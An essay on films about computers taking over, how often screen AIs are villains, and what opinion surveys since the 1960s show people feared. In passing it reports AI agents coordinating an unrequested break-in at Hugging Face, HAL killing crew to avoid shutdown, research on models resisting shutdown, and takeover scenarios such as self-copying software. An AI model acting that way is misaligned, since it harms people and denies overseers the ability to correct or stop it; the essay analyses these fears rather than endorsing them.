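# Films about computers taking over, and what computers have done

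## The fear of computers taking over, and how to test it against events

Stories in which machines seize power from their makers are about a century old. The Czech writer Karel Čapek published a play about such machines in 1920, a generation before anyone built an electronic computer, and film-makers soon followed. The mathematician John McCarthy named artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do work that otherwise takes human thought, around the time of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Cinemas were showing *Forbidden Planet*, which features a robot called Robby, that same year (The Conversation, 2024).

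People now use these stories as evidence about real AI, and they do it in two opposite ways.

### Two arguments from the same films

A common argument is that we can discount present fears of AI because they repeat the plot of old films. For decades, the argument goes, films showed computers taking over, but real computers brought large benefits and no takeover. Kinoafisha, a Russian-language film site, has an everyday version in *«Терминатора» можно обожать*, where the army of metal killers turns out to be smartphones, voice assistants and streaming services.

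Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made a fuller case in June 2023, in an essay of nearly 7,000 words on the site of his firm, a16z. Guzman (2023) covered it the same day in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. Andreessen argues that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, and that the old tales of dangerous invention (Prometheus, Frankenstein, the Terminator) leave out the much larger benefits. He grants that many new technologies also did harm, so a panic alone does not show that there is nothing to worry about. He also makes a separate claim that software is not alive, wants nothing, and will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will. This claim is about the nature of software, so whether it is true does not depend on films about robots.

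Thierer (2022), in *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?*, focuses more on how the films affect policy. He argues that gloomy fiction shapes public debate, legislators then regulate against imagined worst cases, talented people avoid the field, and society loses medicines and machines it would otherwise have had. He doesn't oppose all regulation, and he wants more attention to duller problems such as the safety of drones and driverless cars. His dismissal of the films has held up less well than the rest of his case. It rests on expert opinion that machines would not match human intelligence any time soon, and perhaps never, and he published it in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. By September 2026 even a sceptical article, Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, had to address AI executives' claims, which it calls contentious, that such machines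 already exist.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies use to train their models, also makes this argument. In January 2026 he complained of a "science fiction narrative" that helps neither society nor governments. Landymore, in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*, notes that Huang has a financial interest and that he admitted the critics say many sensible things. By September he was putting the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Even a long record of film plots failing to come true could not justify an estimate of zero.

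The opposite view is that the films were early rather than wrong. James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, told the Canadian broadcaster CTV "I warned you guys in 1984", which Futurism quoted in the title of its article *I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen*. *8 Hollywood films where AI is front and centre* (2026), an Associated Press list published by the South China Morning Post, credits its eight films with foretelling the consequences of AI. The American radio journalists Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow (2026) discussed the same idea in *Cineplexity* after a summer of bad news. Brumfiel brought up the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers) had coordinated an attack that nobody told them to make. He called it science fiction coming to life. But he doubted that a Terminator scenario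 was coming "just yet", and Detrow doubted that AI was anywhere near seizing nuclear silos.

Someone who says a film hasn't come true yet, without naming a date by which it should, has made a claim that no event can refute. Some films give a date, such as the second Terminator film, in which the military computer Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997. Nothing of the kind happened that day. The common argument against the fear also has a weakness, because every year without a takeover counts in its favour, including years when no computer was capable of one.

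Another difficulty is deciding what a film warned about. Cameron told CTV that the biggest danger is the weaponization of AI, which means people using it against each other, but in *The Terminator* the machine attacks people. If people did great damage with AI weapons, whether the film was right would depend on what we take it to be about.

### The portrayals in order

These are the works that come up most often in the dispute, or that mark a change in it:

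- *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot": artificial workers rebel and exterminate humanity.
- *Metropolis* (1927): the ruler of a city uses a robot in a woman's likeness to mislead his workers.
- *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968): a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew.
- *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970): a supercomputer in charge of American nuclear weapons joins its Soviet counterpart and sets up a dictatorship.
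- *WarGames* (1983): a schoolboy nearly starts a nuclear war by playing what he takes for a computer game.
- *The Terminator* (1984): an AI that has started a nuclear war sends a robot back in time to kill the mother of its chief human opponent.
- The Borg (from 1989), in the *Star Trek* series: part-machine beings absorb whole peoples into a single mind.
- *The Matrix* (1999): machines keep humanity in a simulated world and use human bodies as a source of power.
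- *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025): an AI called the Entity seizes one country's nuclear arsenal after another.

HAL is something of a turning point in these stories. KQED points out that H. G. Wells and Jules Verne invented plenty of strange devices but didn't imagine that the devices might want to act on their own, and that HAL impressed the public in a way that scientists had not. Two years later, the computer in *Colossus* set out to control the whole world.

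Nuclear weapons drive four of the nine plots. This fits the history in a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces the theme of uncontrolled science to films that followed the atomic bombs of 1945, such as *Godzilla* and *Dr. Strangelove*. CSIS considers nuclear weapons the only technology yet built that could cause an existential catastrophe, and says popular culture has extended that fear to other inventions.

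### Takeover, malfunction and misuse

Testing the fear of a computer takeover against events requires a strict definition. A takeover happens when a machine gains lasting control over people against their will. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed the academic debate on existential risk, similarly describe the worry as power-seeking intelligences that seize critical infrastructure, or humanity as a whole. A malfunction is unintended harm that a computer causes through a fault or wrong data, while misuse is harm that a person does using a computer.

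An electronic lock on a front door malfunctions if its software crashes and shuts the family out. It is misused if a burglar steals the code and walks in. For a takeover, the lock would have to decide for itself who may enter, ignore the owner, and stop anyone from ever removing it. Locks don't do this, so the takeover example has to be imaginary.

The remedies also differ. Testing and a spare key deal with the crash, and a better code deals with the burglar, but none of these helps much against a machine that resists correction. The Live Science article relies on this difference. Its author expects the most worrying harm to come from large-scale malfunction, in which incomplete systems pursue narrow objectives. He or she thinks a hostile machine would usually stop once somebody cut off its electricity, cooling or network. This is a fair point about a machine in one building, but a weaker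 one about software that can copy itself and run in many places, a possibility the article also raises.

Films seldom keep faults, break-ins and takeovers apart, mainly because of what a plot needs. A screenwriter needs a believable way into the story, and everyone has met a fault or heard of a break-in. The story also needs an opponent that fights back, which only a takeover provides. So *WarGames* opens with a boy breaking into a computer and continues with a computer that cannot tell a game from a war. BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream* describes *The Terminator* as a blend of slasher film and "hi-tech horror". In the film, people have built a defence network, Skynet, to run without human input. The sequel adds that Skynet fights back only after they panic and try to pull the plug.

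Kravtsev's *От симуляции к ядерному ультиматуму*, a Russian-language survey of takeover films, finds that the machines in these films have no need of hatred or human feelings, because it is enough that people trust them with too much power or set the task badly. This somewhat weakens Andreessen's toaster comparison, since most of these plots would work just as well with a machine that is not alive and wants nothing in the human sense.

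The films mix several elements, so both camps can cite the same film by focusing on different parts of its story. On *Cineplexity*, Detrow connects the Terminator films with drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine that rely more and more on AI. Kinoafisha notes of the same films that no Skynet has declared war on anybody.

### Four questions, tried on HAL

Four questions make such claims easier to check.

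1. Did the feared event happen? This requires saying what the event was and, where the story has a date, by when.
2. Did it happen by the mechanism shown? A film can get the damage right and the cause wrong, and people who believed it would then have guarded against the wrong thing.
3. How large was the harm? A plot that kills billions does not come true because a computer fault costs a company a day's business.
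4. Did the portrayal itself change the outcome? A self-defeating warning is one that leads people to act, so that the predicted harm does not occur. Such a warning looks false afterwards, although it did its job.

The fourth complicates the common argument. Thierer holds that films influence policy, and Huang says the same of doom-laden messages. If they are right, the absence of a catastrophe does not clearly show that the films were wrong, because the caution they inspired may have helped prevent one. That caution may equally have prevented nothing and done a great deal of harm, so each case has to be judged on its details.

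HAL 9000 is a good first test case because its story is simple and has clear steps. HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery One* on a voyage to Jupiter. It reports a fault in the ship's antenna that seems not to exist. The two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting the computer, and HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, switches off the life support of the three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman forces his way through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's modules one at a time. The film leaves HAL's motive open, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, gives one. HAL had orders to report information accurately and also to hide the true purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole, and with the crew dead it would no longer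 have to lie.

No computer has killed a crew to avoid disconnection, in 2001 or since, and Greenbaum (2026) maintains in *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026* that nothing of the sort can happen yet. But nobody has sent a crew to Jupiter in a computer's care, so the situation in the film has never arisen. The film also expected a machine like HAL too early. Computers in 2001 could beat the best human chess players but could not hold a conversation like HAL's. Experts had also expected too much too soon. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky advised on the set, and in 1965 another pioneer, Herbert Simon, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Scalzi says in *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI* that "artificial intelligence" in the cinema and in the world are two separate things. The difference was plain in 2001 but is less so now that ordinary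 people talk to computers every day.

Each step in HAL's breakdown has to be judged separately. First, a system that everyone trusts makes a false report. This is a malfunction, and computers have had many. Next come contradictory instructions from people who did not think them through, which are also familiar in engineering. In the last step, the machine acts to prevent its own shutdown. This was only fiction for decades, but researchers now run experiments to look for it in AI models. Even in the story, HAL does not take over in the strict sense, because it loses control of the ship as soon as Bowman reaches the modules.

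In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, four of the five crew members die, compared with three billion people in the Terminator series. In reality, no one has died through the full sequence of events in HAL's story.

Influence is the hardest to judge. HAL plainly affected how people imagine computers. IBM, which had helped with the production, was worried enough to insist that nobody should mistake the homicidal machine's failure for a fault in IBM equipment. But neither HAL's fame nor IBM's worry shows that the film changed a design or led to a new law. Nor can HAL be credited with preventing murderous spaceship computers, since there were no such spaceships to make safe. It is therefore fair to call the film wrong about the event, but not about the opening steps of the mechanism.

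### What a story can be evidence for

A forecaster says what will happen, by when and, ideally, with what probability. Čapek, Kubrick and Cameron were not making forecasts. Writers choose a plot because it holds an audience, and Thierer cites the science writer Matt Ridley's remark that pessimism has always sold tickets. A large number of takeover films is therefore no evidence that a takeover is likely. For the same reason, the failure of those plots to come true is only weak evidence that a takeover is unlikely, a point often left out of the common argument.

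The films seem to reflect the worries of their time more closely than the progress of computing. An article in The Conversation, drawing on a study of more than 50 films, finds that the fear of AI hardly changes while its setting moves from the cold war in the 1950s to the space race in the 1960s and 1970s, video games in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. The films are therefore decent evidence of what troubled people in a given decade, or at least of what studios thought would trouble them.

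Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, argues that people reason from fiction because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. History has few examples of world-ending technology, so people use fictional ones. Research suggests that people do not process fiction and fact in fundamentally different ways. Drezner finds that both experts and ordinary citizens reason from fiction.

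Heffernan, in *Orga is not Mecha*, thinks the habit does damage. She traces the AI industry's talk of superintelligent machines to fiction and regards it as a distraction from the environmental and social harm the industry does now. Huang also calls the fear science fiction, but to defend the industry Heffernan accuses. Neither of them settles whether the fear is justified, because an idea that began in fiction can still turn out to be true.

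A story offers a sequence of causes, written down before the event, that someone can later compare with the record step by step. For *Colossus* to come true, a government would have to give a computer sole command of its nuclear weapons, the computer would have to join forces with a foreign one, and both would have to refuse an order to stop. Military archives provide evidence about the first condition, and laboratory experiments about the last.

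## How often films make the machine the villain

People arguing about AI mostly cite famous films with a hostile machine. These films are a poor guide to cinema as a whole, because people warning against computers leave out films like *WALL-E*, which is about a robot that collects rubbish. Several researchers and bloggers have tried to take a less biased count. They found hostile machines or bleak futures in about a third to nearly two thirds of films, depending largely on which films they included and what they treated as bad.

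### Any film with an AI in it

The largest count is *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* (2025), from Stat Significant, a newsletter that applies statistics to popular culture. It used a model trained to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and classify each film by whether it has an AI character and, if so, whether that character is a friend or foe of humanity. AI appears in about 15% of mainstream films this decade, after one large rise in the 1980s and another that began in the 2010s. The AI is a villain about half the time, and that share has stayed level for seventy years.

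These figures imply that roughly one in thirteen mainstream films now has a villainous AI. Although the share of villains has stayed flat, audiences see many more of them than they did in the 1950s, along with many more friendly robots.

This sample includes films that merely contain an AI, so a helpful robot in the background of a space adventure counts as much as Skynet. This is a sensible way to measure what an ordinary cinemagoer sees, but it is less informative about films whose subject is AI. The choice between friend and foe is also crude. Stat Significant itself mentions *Terminator 2*, in which a heroic AI fights an evil one. Nor does a foe have to threaten all of humanity. HAL, for instance, threatens only the people aboard its ship, so the article's quip that films give AI a 50% chance of seeking our annihilation goes well beyond what was counted.

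A bigger worry is that the labels may be wrong. The article reports no comparison with labels by human readers. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research on language models and stories, concludes that large-scale labelling by such models is not yet always a reliable substitute for expert work. Wikipedia summaries also leave out much of what makes a character ambiguous, so even a careful reader relying on them would mislabel some characters.

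### Films about AI

In *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (Future of Being Human, 2026), Andrew Maynard counted only films in which AI is central to the plot. He wrote it after the AI company Anthropic blamed dystopian fiction for bad behaviour by its models. His corpus has 169 films from 1927 to 2026, covering 31 countries and 21 languages. He built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he calls his "not-always-reliable research assistant", and sorted the films by the kind of future they show.

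Dystopias make up 32% of the films. Another 22% show what Maynard calls continuation, the present with AI added, and 12% show protopia, gradual improvement that never reaches perfection. The remaining third fall into five other categories. The dystopian share has fallen since 1927, and American films are less dystopian than those from Britain or Japan.

The 32% probably understates how bleak these films are. Maynard defines a dystopia as a worse world in which humans suffer but are still the ones whose future is at stake. He puts films in which AI defeats or displaces humanity in a separate category, supersession, so a film about a completed takeover in the strict sense could count as not dystopian. He also labels the AI itself (risk, benefit, neutral or complex), which is closer to measuring how often it is the villain, and he sees a slight trend towards benefit. He says that the categories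 are subjective and that the work is not yet up to the standard of a published study.

An older survey supports this. For Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), Chris Noessel rated the tone of films and some television series going back to 1927. He found that stories about AI started out very negative and gradually softened to slightly negative. The 1960s were the most positive decade, even though HAL appeared then.

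Nadine Hammele used a narrower definition for a 2024 book on Western films from the 1970s to the 2010s. She left out cyborgs and robots from alien planets, which would exclude the Borg. According to Kurpicz-Briki, in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, Hammele found three main narratives:

- In 29 films the AI is a threat, to the whole of society in 15 of them and to individuals in 14.
- In 21 films the AI needs liberating from humans who want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy it.
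- In 20 films the story concerns a relationship with an AI, most often a romance.

If each film counts once, about 41% show the machine as a threat. In the liberation stories, people are the danger instead.

Jason Boyd's *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* sorts 157 films by how they end. In 81 of them people avert the threat, in 56 the AI causes no catastrophe, and in 20 the machines win in a lasting way. So nearly two thirds of the films contain a serious threat from AI, but only about one in eight ends in anything like a takeover. These figures need some caution because the article elsewhere gives the size of the dataset as 61 films, and it defines an outcome called "threat ongoing" that never appears in the totals. But the broad pattern fits Boyd's explanation that mainstream storytelling needs a release, since the machine has to be dangerous enough to carry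 the plot but weak enough for the hero to beat.

### Which films get into the sample

The popularity of the films counted seems to matter a good deal. In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) examined nine films with at least 200,000 votes each on the film database IMDb, and linked the dystopian classics among the live-action films to pessimism about technology. Nine films are too few to show how common such portrayals are, but a great many people have seen them. Maynard notes that his own corpus gives a small independent film the same weight as a blockbuster. The share of films that are dystopian could therefore fall without any fall in their share of ticket sales.

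Language and country matter too. Noessel warns on Sci-fi Interfaces that his survey, IMDb and the review site Rotten Tomatoes most likely all favour films in English. Hammele covered only Western countries, and Kurpicz-Briki notes that attitudes to robots can differ greatly between regions. Maynard's comparison suggests that a Western sample may understate the gloom, at least for the United States.

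### Counting words instead of films

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) sorted passages from film synopses by their vocabulary, without defining a villain in advance. The researchers searched IMDb for keywords related to robots and artificial intelligence, settled on 113 films, and collected 565 pages of synopses. A program called Alceste divided the text into short passages, reduced each word to its root form, and grouped passages that used similar words. It placed 73% of the passages in six classes, which the researchers named based on the words and films in each.

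| Class | Share of classified text | Some typical words | Typical films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 22.11% | ship, rebel, imperial, battle | *Star Wars* series |
| Antagonist | 27.07% | grab, door, shoot, gun | *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Relationship | 16.81% | human, created, artificial, future | *Blade Runner*, *Ghost in the Shell* |
| Production | 13.95% | tell, know, must, enigma | *Interstellar*, *The Imitation Game* |
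| Rule | 11.78% | says, matrix, answer, phone | *The Matrix*, *Eagle Eye* |
| Institution | 8.28% | computer, soviet, president, military | *Colossus*, *WarGames*, *2001* |

The 27.07% is a share of text, not the share of films with an AI villain, so a long series with detailed synopses weighs heavily. The words behind it also describe gunfights, and a police thriller without robots might use many of them. The researchers interpret these passages as portraying a hostile AI, which is reasonable for films like *The Terminator*. The keyword search also included *The Imitation Game*, a biography of the mathematician Alan Turing that has little to do with machines turning on people.

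The study is more useful for distinguishing the forms a machine can take. Peiro and colleagues reduce the six classes to four representations, which differ in whether the AI is an individual or a system and whether it is for or against humanity. They call an individual for humanity "support", an individual against it "antagonist", a system for it "generated" and a system against it "institutional". A robot that chases people through a car park and a computer that runs the state are both foes, but people would have to guard against them in quite different ways.

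### Fears that need no villain

Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted the hopes and fears in them instead of the characters. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) sets out four pairs:

- Immortality and inhumanity: AI might let people live much longer, but they might lose their identity.
- Ease and obsolescence: AI might free people from work, but it might also make them redundant.
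- Gratification and alienation: AI might fulfil people's desires, and people might then have no need of each other.
- Dominance and uprising: AI might give its owners power over others, or it might turn against them.

In Cave and Dihal's scheme, control connects the two halves of each pair. Counting villains mostly captures the fear of an uprising and can easily miss the other three fears. In *Her* (2013), for example, a man falls in love with an operating system that eventually outgrows him. Boyd classifies the film as "no doom", but it is still a fairly sad picture of what AI might do to people, and it is close to what Cave and Dihal call alienation.

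Paula Murphy's *AI in the Movies* (2024), the study behind the article in The Conversation, relies on close reading, which can handle such cases better than a label can. She finds that the fear has lasted, but that films have questioned it more in recent decades and positive portrayals have become more common. She also finds pity for machines that want acceptance but cannot get it, and envy of beings that do not die as we do. The disadvantage of reading films one by one is that "the fear is consistent" remains a judgement, with no percentage that another researcher could try to reproduce.

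### What a steady share of villains suggests

Stat Significant found no shift in the villain's share over the seventy years it covers, although computers changed enormously in that time. In the 1950s they filled rooms and few people had ever used one. They later moved into homes, then into pockets, and now they hold conversations. If screenwriters based their machines on real ones, we would expect the share to have changed too, perhaps falling as people came to rely on computers or rising as they learned about hacking.

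News coverage of AI did change. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) divided *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 into six five-year periods and found that the keywords most closely associated with AI shifted over time. In the early years, for instance, one article connected AI with President Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space.

The machine villain seems to come from the needs of drama and to have little to do with computing. Film AIs are mostly characters with human minds, and stories need some characters to be enemies. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites a study of the 134 most highly rated science-fiction films on IMDb, in which 74 of the 108 AI robots had a human shape and 68 of those could interact almost like a person. Scalzi gives C-3PO from *Star Wars* as the typical case, a robot that can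 improvise and even lie on purpose. Murphy writes in an article for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that film AIs were emotionally intelligent decades before anything like it began to be possible.

I̶t is a plausible inference, but the flat line is weaker support for it than it looks.

If Stat Significant's model mislabels villains as friends, and friends as villains, at the same rate *e*, and the true share of villains is *p*, the measured share will be *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. With an error rate of 30%, a real rise from 40% to 60% would appear as a rise from 46% to 54%, which is easy to mistake for a flat line. A model that guessed at random would find villains about half the time in every decade. There is no evidence that Stat Significant's model was nearly that inaccurate, but without a published error rate, nobody can rule out that its errors hid a real trend.

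The two surveys that do find a trend, Maynard's and Noessel's, also have problems. Maynard's 169 films average about 17 per decade, so a few unusual films could change the result for a decade. Both surveys' results concern the tone of a film or the future it shows, and these could improve while the proportion of hostile machines stayed the same.

A constant share can also hide two changes that cancel out, such as more friendly robots in family films and more murderous ones in horror, and it doesn't show changes in what the villains do. Hammele found that the threatening AIs of the 1970s to the 1990s relied more on physical strength or resilience, while those of the 2010s relied on cunning, manipulation and networks. In that respect, films seem to have followed the technology.

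Technology may also affect whether a film has an AI in it at all. The director Chris Weitz told the NZ Herald that he began *AfrAId* (2024) as a story about companies exploiting personal data. He shifted the focus to a malicious AI after ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E began to astonish people. One director's account doesn't explain a seventy-year trend, and Stat Significant attributes the growth in AI characters mainly to the success of *Star Wars* and later to demand for spectacular franchises. Still, changes like Weitz's would raise the number of AI films without necessarily changing the proportion of villains. A count of AI characters also wouldn't show a shift towards human culprits. In November 2026, *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (Chow, 2026) reported many films about "tech villains", a term that covers people as well as machines.

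The test is also flawed because most of these films concern machines with human-level minds, and for nearly all of the seventy years no such machine existed. Improvements in ordinary software such as word processors gave screenwriters no reason to change their minds about HAL, so even those who followed computing closely might have kept making villains at the same rate. The 2020s are the first decade in which real systems resemble the fictional ones closely enough for a useful comparison, and Stat Significant's count stops halfway through the decade.

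None of these studies reports how often films make villains of other powerful strangers, such as foreign agents, aliens or the heads of large companies. If about half of those characters are villains too, the figure for AI needs no special explanation, but if far fewer are, writers treat machines with a particular suspicion that the needs of drama alone don't explain.

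## What surveys since the 1960s say people feared

Pollsters began asking about computers long before most people had used one. Their surveys show that people were already uneasy about thinking machines in the early 1960s, and that they also had more ordinary worries about jobs, personal files and officials.

### A useful tool and a thinking machine

Robert S. Lee surveyed American adults in 1963 and published the results in 1970. He asked how far they agreed with statements about "electronic brain machines". These included claims that the machines were strange and frightening, that they would bring a better life for the average man, and that they might one day be running our lives for us.

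Lee found two independent attitudes toward computers, rather than a single scale from enthusiasm to worry, as Noble and O'Connor report in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*. One attitude treated the computer as an instrument of human purposes, and the other as something fairly autonomous. In *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies*, Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson (1987) summarise that survey as showing that the public saw the computer as an awesome but useful machine.

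Two attitudes are independent if knowing a person's answer on one doesn't help you guess their answer on the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of people think computers are useful and 40% find them unsettling. If the two attitudes are independent, 32% of people hold both, because 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and another 8% find computers unsettling but not useful. The share who find computers unsettling is then 40% both among people who think they are useful and among people who don't.

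This weakens the argument that the benefits of computers have dispelled the old fear. If the two attitudes are nearly independent, there is little reason to expect that learning how useful computers are will make someone less uneasy about them.

In April 1984, Noble and O'Connor put many of Lee's statements to users of a new computerised library catalogue at the University of New England in Australia. They analysed 271 sets of answers with factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. They found a distrust factor, which accounted for 17.9% of the variation in the answers, and an acceptance factor, which accounted for 13.9%. The two factors were uncorrelated, but this doesn't confirm Lee's result, because they used varimax rotation, a version of the method that produces uncorrelated factors whether or not distrust and acceptance are really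 related.

Of these users, 95.6% accepted the catalogue, although their distrust of computers in general varied widely. This is better evidence that people can distrust computers and still accept a particular one. The figure is probably too high, since people answered the questions on the catalogue's own terminals and anyone who avoided computers would not have taken part.

The users also answered individual questions about misuse and takeover differently. A low score seems to mean agreement, as it does elsewhere in the questionnaire. If so, the users were fairly inclined to agree that computers could serve evil purposes in the wrong hands (an average of 3.10), and much less inclined to agree that computers have minds of their own which the user is powerless to alter (5.73).

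P. R. Morrison had repeated Lee's survey with students at the same university and published the results in 1983. Noble and O'Connor quote his conclusion that worries about lost jobs, dehumanisation, unreliable machines and their power over people's lives had replaced the beneficial tool as the main factor. The main factor is the one on which people differ most, so Morrison's result shows that these worries had become the main thing dividing the students, not that most of them were hostile. Some of the difference from Lee's results may have nothing to do with the twenty years between the surveys, because Lee had surveyed American adults and Morrison surveyed Australian students.

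### Dehumanisation and privacy

In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), which represented computing associations, and *Time* magazine published a national survey. Reese and colleagues report that a little more than half of the sample thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent. A larger share believed that computers would improve life, so some people must have held both views. A 1972 article in the journal *Computer*, probably on the same survey, was titled *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns*.

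*Creative Computing*, a magazine for computer enthusiasts, followed this up with a survey between February and July 1975. Its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) found that 92% of adults agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers, almost the same share as in 1971. More than a third of respondents thought computers dehumanise society to some extent, and about a quarter thought they take more jobs than they create. Nearly half believed computer predictions influence elections, a danger the magazine thought earlier surveys had missed.

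Creative Computing concluded that people had grown more optimistic since 1971 about most uses of computers, though not about credit data banks. Its 843 respondents came from two highly computerised places, which may have made the results more optimistic. However, 543 of them were young, and the young were less optimistic than the adults and felt more threatened, so the mix of ages probably made the results more pessimistic. The apparent fall in fears of dehumanisation, from over half to over a third, is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

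In 1970, one in three Americans told the pollster Louis Harris that they personally worried about invasions of their privacy, according to Creative Computing's *How Much Privacy Should You Have?* (1976). They complained about computers collecting too much information, but also about credit inquiries, tax collection and the census. About ten years later, The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported a Harris survey in which 60% said computers had improved the quality of life and slightly more than half said computers threatened privacy.

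Harris surveyed 1,256 Americans in early September 1983, along with groups of 100 from Congress, large companies, science editors and school superintendents. A telephone company paid for the survey. The Michigan Daily's *Big Brother is here, poll says* (1983) gives the results for the public:

- 84% thought it would be easy to put together a file on them covering their credit, jobs, phone calls, purchases and travel.
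- 69% thought that the society in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the state watches everyone, was at least "somewhat close".
- 83% thought that science and technology had done more good than harm.

More than half also considered computers a threat to personal privacy, including more than half of those most familiar with the new technologies, so the fear did not come only from unfamiliarity. By then, 45% of the public said they knew how to use a computer, and 10% owned one.

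Reese and colleagues found something similar in telephone interviews with 1,076 Texans between February and May 1984. They found that 58% thought new communication technology would give them more control over what they watched and read, and 52% thought the government would be able to use it to invade people's privacy. Older people gave gloomier answers than younger ones to most of the other questions, but age, education and income together explained only about 1% of the variation in the answers on privacy.

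The team also found that its five questions did not measure one general optimism or pessimism about technology. No pair of answers had a correlation above 0.20, except those to two questions about who would be able to afford and benefit from technology. Like Lee's result, this suggests that "Are people for or against computers?" is a poor survey question.

The questions about privacy changed from one survey to the next:

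| Date | Source | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Creative Computing, on a Harris poll | They personally worried about invasions of privacy | About 33% |
| Reported 1980 | The Christian Science Monitor, on a Harris survey | Computers present a threat to privacy | Just over 50% |
| Reported 1980 | The same survey | Computers make it easier to obtain confidential information improperly | 80% |
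| 1983 | The Michigan Daily, on a Harris survey | Computers are a threat to personal privacy | Over 50% |
| 1983 | The same survey | Computerised records are vulnerable to outside tampering | 88% |
| 1984 | Reese and colleagues, Texas only | The government will be able to use new communication technology to invade privacy | 52% |

The first and last Harris figures come from different questions, so the table doesn't show a rise in concern from a third to nearly nine tenths. You can believe that someone could tamper with your records without worrying about it personally. The two most comparable figures, from the surveys reported in 1980 and 1983, are both just above half. Concern about privacy probably grew during the 1970s, but these surveys don't show it growing much in the early 1980s.

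The evidence that other fears faded is weaker. Awe seems to have become less menacing. Lee had found it associated with the idea of computers as thinking machines, whereas Australian library users who called computers amazing enough to "stagger your imagination" tended to accept them. Fear of dehumanisation may have faded too, but it was still common among Morrison's students in the 1980s.

Newspapers offer some evidence for the three decades to 2016. Fast and Horvitz, who traced the changing keywords in *New York Times* articles about AI, also measured the hopes and worries in them. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found interest rising after 2009 and more positive coverage than negative. Concern about loss of control and about ethics grew in the later years, as did hope for AI in healthcare. Journalists chose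 these subjects, so the coverage is only indirect evidence of what readers feared. It does show that worry about control was growing, alongside optimism, several years before ChatGPT.

### What people say about AI

Brauner and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements on what AI might do in the next ten years. These ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. People thought many of the developments were likely, but often saw them as having high risks, limited benefits and little value.

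Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in overall value. Benefit had the larger weight, at 0.710 against −0.504 for risk, and likelihood had no significant weight. The 96.4% is based on each statement's average rating across a couple of hundred people, which removes most individual differences, so it doesn't mean that one person's opinion could be predicted that accurately. The result suggests that showing people a use for AI can improve their opinion of it even when they still consider it risky.

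Brauner and colleagues also cite research showing that people tend to see the technologies they consider risky as less useful. This can be consistent with Lee's finding, because he compared different people's views of a single technology, the computer. People could, on average, rate nuclear power as riskier and less useful than bicycles, even if those who worry most about nuclear power are no more likely than others to call it useless.

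*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic experts on AI. The experts thought the AI developments they were asked about were more likely, less risky, more beneficial and better overall than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The two groups gave similar ratings to medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI, but disagreed about AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions. Each expert rated 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated any one statement, which makes the general gap more reliable than the gap on a particular subject.

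It isn't obvious that the public should move towards the experts' views. Academics who work on AI know more about what it can do, but they also chose the field and may gain from its success. How much power to give a machine in court is also partly a question of values, and expertise in AI gives them no special authority on that.

Knowing more about AI does not reliably make people less worried about it. Brauner and colleagues review some studies that link familiarity with AI to greater trust, but Lee and others (2024) found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier.

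Takeover was not the main fear in the other surveys in that review. Elsey and Moss (2023) found that Americans generally expected more benefit than harm from AI, and worried more about concrete problems such as lost jobs than about human extinction. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) tested four hopeful and four fearful stories about AI in a British survey, and people thought the benefits outweighed the concerns in only two of the eight. Respondents also felt powerless over the development of AI, but this was a fear of losing control to other people, because they thought governments and companies were driving it.

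All these answers predate July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so they can't show whether that incident changed anyone's mind.

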